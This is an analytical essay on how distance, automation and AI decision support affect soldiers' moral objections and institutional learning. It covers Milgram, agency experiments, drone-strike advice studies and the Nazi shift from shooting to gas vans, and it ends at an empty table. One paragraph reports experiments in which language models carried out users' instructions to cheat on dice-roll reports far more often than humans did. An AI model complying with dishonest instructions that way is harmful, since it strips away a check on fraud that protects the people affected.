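# Moral distance, moral injury and organizational learning when AI carries out lethal decisions

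## How distance from killing might affect what an institution learns

Armies and prisons rely on soldiers, pilots and execution staff to carry out decisions to kill that others have made. Some of them recoil, refuse, fall ill afterwards or report what they saw, and occasionally the institution changes as a result. Weapons and procedures have moved many of these people away from the deaths they help to cause, and software now proposes targets that an officer can approve from a screen.

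Suppose a missile destroys a family's house because a program classed it as a barracks. No soldier or pilot was watching, and the officer who approved the strike saw only a set of coordinates. The neighbours know at once that the strike was wrong, but it is much less certain that anyone in the army will find out or that the next strike will go differently.

The worry about distance from killing is older than AI. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes AI as the latest stage of a long trend separating those who use force from those who suffer it, which runs from long-range artillery through strategic bombing to precision weapons fired from afar. On this view, AI speeds up the trend but does not change the moral structure governing force. That may be right about who ought to answer for a killing, but it does not settle whether those people will ever learn that something went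 wrong.

### Moral distance

Moral distance is anything physical, psychological or organizational that makes a person who causes harm less vividly aware of the victim or of their own part in the harm. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus distinguishes geographical, psychological, causal and temporal distance in *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. His example of temporal distance is a landmine that kills someone twenty years after a soldier buried it. To compare ways of killing, it helps to separate physical distance (how far away the victim is), visual distance (how much of the victim the killer sees) and bureaucratic distance (how many people and procedures stand between a person's act and the death).

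People who are distant from a killing often still see it. A drone operator may sit on the other side of the world and still, as *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* emphasizes, watch people die in real time through a powerful camera. A general may order a killing and watch his troops carry it out.

Closeness doesn't guarantee a reaction either. Leveringhaus notes that during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Hutu killers hacked their neighbours to death at arm's length while speaking of crushing cockroaches. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz recount the immense guilt that Claude Eatherly, a US Air Force pilot with a fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima, felt afterwards despite his distance from the victims. He was by then a psychiatric patient corresponding with the philosopher Günther Anders. Two cases can't show how common such indifference or guilt is, but they do rule out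 the simple version of the theory, in which indifference always increases with distance.

### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or sense of betrayal after an event that violates one's moral beliefs. The term's two main sources define it differently. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who spent twenty years treating Vietnam veterans in Boston, defines it in *Moral Injury* (2014) as a betrayal of what is right, in a high-stakes situation, by someone who holds legitimate authority. Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009), in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, place more emphasis on the person's own conduct, saying that the injury can come from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral convictions. Shay regards the two definitions as complementary, since a superior's order can lead a soldier to do something he cannot forgive himself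 for.

Neither version of moral injury is the same as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), though the conditions overlap and one person can have both. Shay describes PTSD as sensible adaptations to other people trying to kill you, persisting after the danger has passed. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened a category in its diagnostic manual to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The Human Flourishing Program (2025), the Harvard group that pressed for the change, says it marks moral struggles as deserving clinical attention without treating them as pathological.

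The science of moral injury is weaker than the term's popularity suggests. Litz (2025) calls it "immature" in *Moral injury*, a review of the field he helped to found. He counted 2,569 publications since 2009 with the phrase in the title, of which 331 were peer-reviewed empirical studies. Only 98 of those assessed moral injury, exposure to potentially injurious events, or a proxy such as depression as an outcome. The most widely used questionnaire mixes up what happened to people with how much it bothered them. In two nationally representative surveys of American veterans that used it, between 10.8% and 18.8% reported transgressions of their own and between 25.5% and 41.1% reported betrayals, depending on what the researchers counted as a yes.

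Such distress would be a poor warning signal for an institution. Litz and colleagues draw on research that separates guilt, which is about a particular act and often leads people to make amends, from shame, which is about the whole self and leads them to withdraw and hide. A soldier who feels guilty may go to his commander, but one who feels ashamed may tell nobody for decades. The worse the act, the more likely shame is to keep him silent. Litz and colleagues also suggest that some therapists unintentionally signal that they would rather not hear about it.

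Distress can also follow an act that the rules allow. Shay retells the story of a Marine sniper at Fallujah who saw through his scope an enemy sniper with a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine believed that the law of war permitted the shot and that he owed it to the men he was protecting. He fired and saw the round land, and Shay thinks he will probably live with the memory for the rest of his life. An army that looked into his distress could find no breach of its rules and might still have reason to review them.

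### Moral disengagement and automation bias

Many people who do harm feel little distress. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off self-condemnation. His theory holds that ordinary people keep their moral standards but that these standards restrain them only when activated. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) describes eight mechanisms. Three make the act seem more acceptable, two obscure the actor's part in it, one hides its effects, and two change how the actor sees the victim.

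| Mechanism | How it works | Example from Bandura |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The act serves a worthy cause | Soldiers see themselves as fighting ruthless oppressors |
| Euphemistic labelling | A harmless name covers the act | Bombing becomes "servicing the target" |
| Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the act look mild | Defenders of the Vietnam War set its destruction against Communist enslavement |
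| Displacement of responsibility | The order-giver carries the blame | Nazi prison commandants said they had followed orders |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many hands share the act, so nobody owns it | People attend to the details of their own subtask |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | The harm stays out of sight or out of belief | An arms dealer took care not to learn what buyers did with his goods |
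| Dehumanization | The victim stops counting as a person | Greek torturers called their victims "worms" |
| Attribution of blame | The victim or the circumstances forced it | Attackers present violence as a response to provocation |

Distance most directly affects the mechanisms in the middle of the table. Bandura argues that people find it easier to hurt others when they cannot see them suffer, and that intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor face its result, disengage most easily. Those at the top disengage differently, by avoiding questions whose answers they would have to act on.

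Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is a different failing that can produce the same silence. A conscientious officer who has not morally disengaged can still approve a bad target because the software is usually right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, links over-reliance on automated systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is premature distrust of a machine's output.

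Evidence on soldiers in particular is limited. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries, and found that the cadets' trust in algorithmic advice was better calibrated. This is mildly reassuring about training, but the cadets were taking part in a survey experiment, and the result may not hold for officers working through a target list in wartime.

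### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Organizational learning here means a lasting change in an institution's rules, tools or aims in response to experience. The theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön divided it into two kinds. Their *What Is an Organization That It May Learn?* defines single-loop learning as a change in members' strategies, or in the assumptions behind them, that leaves the organization's values alone. In double-loop learning the values change as well. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) illustrates the difference with a thermostat. Switching the heating on to hold a room at 68 degrees is single-loop learning, while asking whether 68 is the right setting would be double-loop. An army that has bombed the wrong house can correct its map, or it can ask whether it should be bombing houses on that kind of evidence at all.

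Neither kind of learning is good in itself. Argyris and Schön point out that Adolf Eichmann's bureaucracy learned during the Second World War to send its victims to the gas chambers more efficiently. An institution that discovers its killers are suffering may learn to protect them from that suffering while the killing continues.

Argyris also explains why bad news gets diluted as it moves up an organization. People on the spot know specific details. Senior managers oversee too many sites to absorb them, so they rely on abstract figures that leave them out. Subordinates who expect those figures to be used unfairly against them may withhold or doctor information. He describes a large newspaper whose senior managers were locked in win-lose rivalry and hoped that a tighter financial information system would end it. A year later, some errors had gone, but the difficult ones were now hidden within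 the new system. His evidence comes from companies he studied or advised, so it is uncertain how well it applies to armies, though they also have hierarchies and use abstract figures.

### The feedback hypothesis

Moral feedback is evidence that an act was wrong, carried by the distress, doubt, refusal or report of those involved, that reaches people able to change practice. For it to work, four things have to happen in order:

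1. **Perception.** Someone involved perceives the harm.
2. **Objection.** That person is moved to object.
3. **Transmission.** The objection reaches someone with power.
4. **Change.** Practice changes.

The hypothesis is that distance, bureaucracy and machines weaken this chain, so institutions that kill remotely keep making mistakes that closer contact would have exposed. The chain fails if any one of its four links is lost.

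Perception fails when nobody on the attacking side sees the result. The landmine is the plain case.

Seeing harm is not always enough to make people object to it. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers on the ground killed about 500 Vietnamese women, children and elderly men. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who came upon the massacre, saw a terrified woman holding a baby, with another child clinging to her leg. As Bandura recounts, Thompson put his aircraft in the line of fire, ordered his gunner to shoot any American who tried to harm the family, and got about a dozen villagers out with the help of other helicopters. Bandura attributes Thompson's intervention to seeing the family, but the soldiers in the village could also see the people they were killing and kept shooting.

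Shame and doctored reports can keep moral feedback from reaching an institution, but an objection can also arrive intact and change nothing. Rambish's (2025) master's thesis, *The Combatant-Institution Proximity Framework as a Tool for Understanding Moral Injury*, opens with a helicopter platoon commander in Vietnam who approached his target, saw what looked like a peaceful village, and radioed his superiors that these appeared to be civilians. They answered, "Waste them all." His platoon killed them, and more than fifty years later he still suffers from it. The account is second-hand, from a therapist who altered the man's name and rank. If the account is accurate, the commander recognized the problem and reported it, but his superiors ordered the killing anyway, with no automation involved. Anyone who argues that automation will destroy moral feedback has to account for how badly that feedback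 sometimes worked before.

Other channels can carry the same information. Investigators can reconstruct a strike, and sensor records can preserve what no crew member reported. Journalists can publish, victims can testify and courts can compel answers. These channels can matter a great deal. Bandura thinks one photograph of a Vietnamese girl burned by napalm probably did more to turn Americans against the war than countless written reports. He adds that the military responded by keeping cameras away from battlefields, so outside channels can also be blocked.

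They also depend on the inside channel more than they seem to. An investigation usually begins because somebody complained, and stored video is useless until somebody has a reason to watch it. Leveringhaus describes a further difficulty for courts, which is that when each person in a long chain contributes only a little to a war crime, none of them may have contributed enough to be held responsible.

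### A toy calculation

An invented example shows why the number of witnesses might matter. Suppose that *n* members of a force witness a wrongful strike, and that each reports it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose each witness has a 5% chance of reporting what they saw. With 20 witnesses, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. With 3 it is about 14%, and with 1 it is 5%. A procedure that replaces a platoon with a small crew could therefore lose most of its reports even though nobody has become more callous.

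A better view can offset the smaller number of witnesses by making each one more likely to report. Three witnesses would match the twenty if each had about a 29% chance of reporting, which is conceivable for a crew that has watched a family for hours through a good camera. Whether remote killing produces fewer reports depends on both the number of witnesses and each witness's chance of reporting, *p*, which is hard to measure.

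The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that witnesses decide independently whether to report. Members of a unit share commanders, loyalties and beliefs about what happens to people who report. Suppose that in half of all units nobody ever reports, and in the other half each witness reports with probability 0.10. The average probability is still 0.05, but the chance of a report from 20 witnesses falls from 64% to about 44%, while for 3 witnesses it barely changes. A shared culture of silence therefore removes much of the advantage of having more witnesses. Diffusion of responsibility can also lower the chance of a report, if each witness assumes that someone else will speak. If it reduces each witness's probability of reporting to 0.01, the chance of a report from 20 witnesses is only 18%.

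Reports do not always lead to corrections. If half of all reports reach someone with power, and one in five of those leads to a change, the 64% falls to about 6%. On these made-up figures, an institution would gain more from responding better to reports than from adding witnesses.

### Three degrees of machine involvement

"AI in warfare" covers arrangements that affect the chain in different places.

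- **A remote human fires.** The machine carries the weapon and the camera, and a person chooses the target and releases the weapon. Physical distance is large and visual distance may be small. Drone crews can develop symptoms of their own, so perception often survives.
- **Software proposes and a human approves.** A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a human formally approves the attack. The United States used such systems in its war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment*. Here a person remains in the procedure but may know the victim only as an entry on a list, and automation bias can stop a doubt from forming.
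- **The weapon selects and attacks.** An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Leveringhaus observes that the person who programs it, unlike a drone operator, will see neither the target nor the aftermath. His strongest objection concerns the time before the strike: an automated sequence removes the opportunity to reconsider, even where the law would permit the killing.

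People are still involved even in the last arrangement. Someone decides to launch, and someone may carry out a battle damage assessment, a military review in up to three phases of what a strike hit and achieved. *Conscientious Centaurs* disputes the assumption that machines only add distance. Soldiers who fight in teams with machines may become "enmeshed" with them, and so face new kinds of moral exposure and perhaps moral injury. If so, people will still feel distress after automation. Someone may feel responsible without knowing who died, which would be miserable for that person and of little use to anyone trying to prevent the next mistake.

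The only way to test the hypothesis is to examine particular killings and ask the same questions about a firing squad as about a target list: who saw the harm, who objected, what happened to the objection, and whether the institution afterwards changed its aims, its methods or nothing.

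## Laboratory experiments on causing harm at a distance or through a machine

A researcher in a laboratory can move the victim into the next room, or put a machine between the participant and the harm, and keep almost everything else the same, which is never possible in wars or prisons. But the harm has to be fake, mild or done to something other than a person. Psychologists have used such experiments to measure how willing people are to hurt someone, how strongly they feel that the act is their own, and how readily they defer to a machine. None of these experiments measured whether anyone later reported a wrong or got it corrected. They are mainly evidence about the second link in the chain of moral feedback, whether a person who could object does so.

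### Distance from the victim

Between August 1961 and May 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a man electric shocks when he made mistakes in a word-learning test. The voltage rose in steps to 450. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Most retellings give a single result, that nearly two-thirds of the volunteers went all the way, but Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, brought the results together. These are the versions that matter most for distance:

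| Version | Volunteers who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room, silent | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Victim in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Volunteer holds the victim's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Victim is a friend or relative, in another room | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| A peer gives the shocks while the volunteer reads out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
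| Experimenter leaves and the volunteer carries on alone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Obedience fell as the victim came nearer, but unevenly. It hardly changed when volunteers could hear him cry out through the wall, and fell most when he was in the same room. When they had to hold his hand down, it fell by only four more people, which could easily be chance. Because each version of the experiment was so small, Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of them, with 740 volunteers in total, and tested 14 features at once. Volunteers were less likely to continue if they were near the victim, had a personal tie to him or took a direct part in giving the shock.

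Most volunteers carried on even though they could hear from the man's cries that he was suffering. Knowing about harm is therefore not enough to make people refuse, at least with an experimenter standing over them. The same-room version added sight and physical presence together, so it can't separate the effect of sight, which is all a drone crew has, from the effect of presence.

Volunteers were most obedient when they had a supporting job. With a peer pressing the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. The peer was an actor too, and his example may have encouraged them. But only 29 of 40 stayed to the end when they pressed the switch themselves and two peers urged them to go on, so the division of labour probably explains a good part of the result. In 1974 the psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann compared people who passed on an order to give shocks with people who carried it out. *Commanding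 or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) summarizes earlier experiments of this kind as showing that intermediaries obey more than people who perform the act or give the order.

Distance from the authority, by contrast, reduced obedience. When the experimenter left the room, less than a quarter of participants obeyed. Remote warfare usually increases only the distance from the victim, since an operator thousands of miles away may have a superior in the same room or on the headset.

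In 2017 Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tried to measure killing itself, using ladybugs. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that participants operated a fake machine that they believed killed the insects. Those in the same room as the machine killed fewer than those who operated it remotely. Among remote operators, believing that the machine was in another state rather than another room did not significantly increase the number killed. The researchers concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. Killing an insect is very different from killing a person, but the pattern resembles Milgram's, with the important difference being whether the participant was in the room. If that holds for killing people, operators may be in much the same moral position whether they are a few miles from the target or on another continent.

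### The dispute over Milgram

Milgram's reputation has suffered over the past two decades. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) draws on archival work suggesting that he adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance, then presented the result as a rich theoretical discovery after journal editors had called it a mere demonstration. Textbooks have added to the problem by leaving out many versions of his experiment. Haslam and colleagues checked ten textbooks and found that they covered 7.6 versions on average, and that nine versions appeared in none of them. Across the 21 versions they pooled, only 43.6% of volunteers reached 450 volts, so most of Milgram's subjects refused at some point.

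These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that two-thirds of ordinary people will kill a stranger on request. They weaken the comparison between versions of the experiment less, because any tuning of the procedure to produce obedience applied whether the victim was silent or visible. *Manufacturing Pessimism* itself accepts that the studies have merit as demonstrations of how situations influence people.

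In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) raise the more awkward objection that volunteers may have guessed that the shocks were fake. Volunteers who couldn't see the victim may have found it easier to doubt that he was hurt, in which case some of the apparent effect of distance was due to doubt. This would weaken Milgram's experiments as evidence about cruelty, but it would matter less for moral feedback, because disbelief in distant harm is one of the mechanisms on Bandura's list and can keep people from objecting just as well as indifference can.

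Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of someone else's will. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people do terrible things because they identify with authorities who present those things as virtuous. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.) *Shock Treatment* cites historical research in support of this view, including evidence that Eichmann organized deportations with zeal and initiative.

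Defenders of Milgram's account have replied with his own data. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) points to a version of his experiment that produced one of the highest rates of obedience, even though social psychologists estimated that volunteers would identify more with the victim than with the experimenter. The paper also cites recent work in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test, which is hard to explain by devotion to science.

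Which side of this disagreement is right affects what an institution could hope to hear from people afterwards. Someone who felt like an instrument may have doubts once the order-giver has gone, while a committed follower believes he did something worthwhile and has nothing to report. Neither side has tested this, and both kinds of person probably exist.

### Orders and the sense of agency

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a virtual victim in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* because, they explain, the ethical controversy over Milgram's work has made it impossible to repeat directly. Caspar and colleagues (2016) instead used real but tolerable harm and no deception. Two volunteers took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could earn a little extra by taking money from the victim or, in another group, by giving the victim a painful electric shock.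 Sometimes the agent chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do.

The researchers wanted to know whether people who say they were "only obeying orders" experience their actions differently or are just making excuses. Asking them directly invites excuses, so the experiment used an indirect measure. Each key press triggered a tone after a short delay, and the agent estimated the delay. People tend to perceive the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of having caused what happens.

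Agents estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those for passive movements. In a second experiment, participants rated their responsibility at 87% when they chose and 35% when they followed orders, and their brains' electrical response to the tone was weaker under orders.

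The change in timing was about the same whether the order was to hurt the victim or to spare her. Orders therefore seem to weaken the sense of authorship in general, and the result does not show that they make people numb to pain. In the first experiment, agents still gave shocks on about half the trials when they were free to choose.

*Only giving orders?*, a follow-up study, found that people who gave coercive orders also had a reduced sense of agency, so there was little sign that the responsibility lost by the subordinate had passed to the commander. If that is typical, a whole chain of command can carry out a killing without anyone in it feeling fully responsible.

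Caspar and colleagues then replaced the subordinate with a machine. In two studies, with 40 and 48 volunteers, participants either decided for themselves whether to order a shock or relayed the experimenter's order. Those who decided gave their orders to a human in some rounds and to a simple button-pressing robot in others. They earned five cents for each shock. The results do not fit the idea that machines make people callous:

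- **Harm.** Participants who could choose ordered about 24 shocks in 60 trials in the first study and 22 or 23 in the second, whether a human or a robot carried them out.
- **Responsibility.** In the second study, they rated their responsibility at 86% with the robot and 76% with the human. In the first there was no clear difference (82% and 81%). Participants who relayed orders gave ratings of about 56% in both.
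- **Response to pain.** In the second study, one measure of the brain's response to the victim's pain was stronger when the robot gave the shock.

A likely explanation is that a commander can share the blame with a human subordinate but not with a button-pusher. This evidence suggests that the human intermediary is the person to worry about. But in each study, ten intermediaries deliberately spared the victim on some trials after being ordered to shock, whereas a machine in their place would have passed the order on.

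The brain measurements exclude participants who gave very few shocks, because the researchers needed enough shocks from each person for a reliable signal. This removed 12 of 40 participants in the first study and 11 of 48 in the second. The exclusion was statistically sound, but it leaves an important gap, because the brain results describe only people who were fairly willing to give shocks. The people left out might have been the most likely to complain.

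### Machines that give advice

People respond differently to a decision-support system, which makes a judgement, than to a robot that only presses a button. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine could change someone's mind about a simulated drone strike. The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation left by a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds apiece, each with a symbol showing whether enemies or civilians occupied the site. One photograph reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

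The robot's advice was random. It disagreed with the participant half the time, whatever the truth.

| | Experiment 1: 135 undergraduates | Experiment 2: 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

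In the online experiment, participants' final identifications were less accurate than chance when a robot disagreed with them. The robot's form made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it, and participants still changed their identifications 65% of the time when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box. They were somewhat less likely to change an identification from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is the safer tendency.

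Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and from the experimenter's perspective it was, but deferring was more reasonable for participants than it sounds. The robot said that it could make mistakes but that it was programmed to process this kind of image, while participants had only a brief glimpse and were moderately confident in their own answers. Even a perfect robot would have disagreed with a typical undergraduate on three or four of the 12 trials, and few people would notice that this one disagreed on six. The participants' main difficulty was that they never saw the results of their decisions or learned who had been right, so they had no way to discover that the robot's advice was useless. Soldiers who approve a machine's targets and never learn who died would have the same difficulty, however conscientious they were.

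People seem warier of a machine that gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared a robot adviser with a human one on military ethical dilemmas. Participants often questioned the robot's standing to advise them at all. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. The contrast with Holbrook and colleagues' results may be partly due to method, because they observed what people did, while this study used people's own accounts of their reasoning. Even if the difference is real, it is only limited reassurance, because targeting software can present its output as a factual finding, such as whether a building is a barracks. An officer who would never take moral instruction from a computer may accept that finding and let it settle most of the decision.

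Advice also seems to change how responsible people feel. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested military cadets. According to the study's preprint, the cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They took less responsibility when working with either of two AIs than without one. Yet their implicit sense of agency, the kind Caspar measured, rose in the morally difficult trials. The cadets may still have felt that the hard decisions were their own but been less willing to say so. For an institution that relies on people coming forward, that willingness is more useful than the feeling.

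### Machines that carry out instructions

Handing a task to an AI can also remove the person who might have refused it. The best evidence concerns cheating rather than violence. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, many of them using a game in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about half when they chose the data from which a machine would learn, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

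The researchers think a vague instruction lets people obtain a dishonest result without spelling it out. That is plausible, but the dial exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone turning it at random would have been counted as cheating 86% of the time. The pattern held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they measured dishonesty on a continuous scale, though random settings would have affected those checks too. The drop from 95% to 75% doesn't have this problem, because people would not write a full set of dishonest rules by accident.

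When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from humans as from machines. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the task. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance most, and general reminders about fairness worked less well. Newer models have since replaced all four, including GPT-4, so the exact rates are out of date. The more lasting finding is that human agents in these experiments acted as a check on cheating that nobody had designed, whereas the models had such a check only when someone wrote it into their instructions.

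Conscientious people may be especially likely to delegate moral decisions to AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave less. Prosocial participants, who are more uncomfortable with being selfish, were more likely to involve it than selfish ones. Because participants chose whether to use the AI, it may not have caused them to give less. If conscientious people use machines to ease their consciences, the soldiers most likely to object to a lethal decision could stop objecting once an AI is involved.

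*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that outside observers blamed a human-robot team for harm about as much as an all-human team. They also blamed the AI itself, which is less useful because it puts no pressure on the people who chose the software. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which changing "the AI system was used to advise" to "Dr. AI advised" changed whom readers held responsible. Readers with experience of such systems were less affected.

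### Students and trained soldiers

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and the tasks were artificial. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military targeting, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Soldiers might defer less because they know the equipment and its faults. The West Point cadets' trust in algorithms was better calibrated than the public's, which supports this possibility. But soldiers might also defer more, because months of working with a system that is usually right produce automation bias. No experiment with random advice and professional targeting staff has shown which effect is larger.

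Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, repeated the shock experiment with 39 civilian students and 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium. The civilians showed the usual loss of agency under orders, but the cadets did not, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. The results were the same whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

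A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. The privates resembled the junior cadets. The senior cadets had a sense of agency like that of civilians when they chose freely, and their brains responded strongly to the outcome even under orders. The researchers suggest that training in accountability restores the sense of agency that training in obedience reduces. However, the study did not follow anyone over time, and the senior cadets also had far more education than the privates. Selection is a less likely explanation, since the junior cadets who later stayed in the military had shown a weaker sense of agency than those who left.

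So the civilian results do not apply directly to soldiers. An experiment on students will overestimate how much a particular order changes a private's sense of agency, and may not show that the private's sense of agency is weaker all the time. It may also overestimate how natural it feels to refuse. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), which compared officer cadets with civilians, found that the cadets had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed, even when they did so to spare the victim.

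An army would most want to know whether a strong sense of agency helps soldiers resist an illegal order. Caspar and colleagues could not study this in their 2020 experiments because hardly anyone disobeyed. Two of the 80 volunteers in the first study withdrew when they were due to stop being the victim and start giving the shocks. The researchers left both out of the main analysis and reported their observations about them in a supplement.

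## How German killing units moved from shooting to gas, 1941–1942

In 1941, policemen and members of the SS, the Nazi force that Heinrich Himmler commanded, shot Jewish men, women and children at close range in the German-occupied Soviet Union, sometimes for days at a time. Many of the shooters were distressed by the killing, and Himmler knew. He and his officers responded by looking for ways of killing that would be easier on the men. If killers' distress corrects institutions, it should have done so in this case.

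The Nazis called such methods "humane", though most of what they meant by the word was for the killers' benefit. Russell (2019), in *The Nazi's Pursuit for a "Humane" Method of Killing*, reconstructs their criteria: the victims would not know they were about to die; the killers would not have to touch, see or hear them; the bodies would show no wounds; and death would be instant.

### Distress among the shooters

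Four Einsatzgruppen, mobile SS and police units, followed the invading army. Their orders covered Communist officials, Jews in party or state posts and "other radical elements", a phrase vague enough to include almost anyone. Einsatzgruppe B reported about 71,600 killings between July and December 1941, according to Holocaust Controversies (2016), a blog that works from German archives and interrogation records. That summer the units began to shoot women and children as well as men, which Kay, in *Transition to Genocide, July 1941*, regards as the step to genocide. The aim of the killing expanded in the same months that the shooters' distress became obvious.

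After the war a police reservist said that he and all his comrades were physically and mentally finished after such an action. Another remembered a sergeant's breakdown during a two-day massacre. Men under investigation had good reason to describe themselves as sufferers, so their testimony needs support from wartime sources, and some exists. In November 1941 the lawyer Helmuth von Moltke wrote to his wife about a hospital for SS men who had broken down while executing women and children. The following March the chief SS doctor told Himmler that Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the senior SS and police commander in central Russia, had nervous exhaustion connected with shootings he had supervised. Russell also cites an army psychiatrist who believed that the shootings had left about 20% of the men with psychological disorders. This was one doctor's impression, and he knew many of these men as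 patients.

Commanders treated the distress as a practical problem and partly solved it as they went. They handed out vodka and arranged social evenings and excursions to take the men's minds off the killing. Some had several men fire at each victim so that nobody had to feel personally responsible. Squads learned to turn the victims round to avoid seeing their faces, and later to shoot them in the neck, which left less visible injury. Friedrich Jeckeln, the SS and police commander in the south, went furthest by dividing the labour. Some men collected clothes and valuables, others made the victims lie down in rows, and the marksmen only had to fire. At Babi Yar, a ravine at Kiev, units under his direction killed 33,771 Jews in two days in September 1941. Russell compares these changes to Milgram's gradual refinement of his experiment. The comparison is apt in one respect, because in both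 cases the organizers learned from complaints about strain what to adjust so that people would carry on.

Walter Stahlecker, the commander of Einsatzgruppe A, openly refused a request to kill psychiatric patients, which freed his men from the job but did not help the patients. His unit had already shot 748 psychiatric patients in Lithuania when the army asked it to do the same at another hospital. Stahlecker declined and told Himmler that if the army thought such work necessary, it should do it itself. Himmler then decided to fly in a different unit, equipped with gas, to kill patients at Novgorod.

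### Himmler at Minsk

On 15 August 1941 Himmler watched a shooting near Minsk, and popular accounts often trace the gas vans to that morning. In the familiar version, a piece of brain hit his coat, he vomited, and he then ordered a gentler method. Some parts of this story are much better sourced than others.

Himmler's diary records that he attended the execution. Only his adjutant, Karl Wolff, said that he vomited. Bach-Zelewski, who was also there, said that Himmler was pale but denied that he cried or threw up. The policeman who commanded one of the firing squads recalled that Himmler walked up to the pit, noticed that a man was still alive and ordered the policeman to shoot him. Afterwards Himmler was well enough to make a speech. According to seven witnesses who later summarized it for a German court, he said that the task was difficult but necessary and that he and Hitler had assumed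 responsibility for it. Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility, which in this case the order-giver himself offered to the shooters.

Bach-Zelewski is the only direct witness to the order to find another method. He said that Himmler visited an asylum later that day and told Arthur Nebe, the head of Einsatzgruppe B, to kill the patients in a more humane way than shooting. He is also the source of a warning, quoted in Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors*, that the SS was turning its men into "either neurotics or savages". He is a poor witness because he was a mass murderer describing his own concern for his men, but other evidence supports parts of his account. He mentioned the asylum visit before Himmler's diary, which confirms it, became available. The day after the shooting, he cabled a colleague to ask for a demonstration by a unit that had been gassing psychiatric patients in occupied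 Poland. Himmler therefore probably gave the order, even if the vomiting is an embellishment.

Beer, in *The Development of the Gas-van in the Murdering of the Jews*, dates the steps that followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
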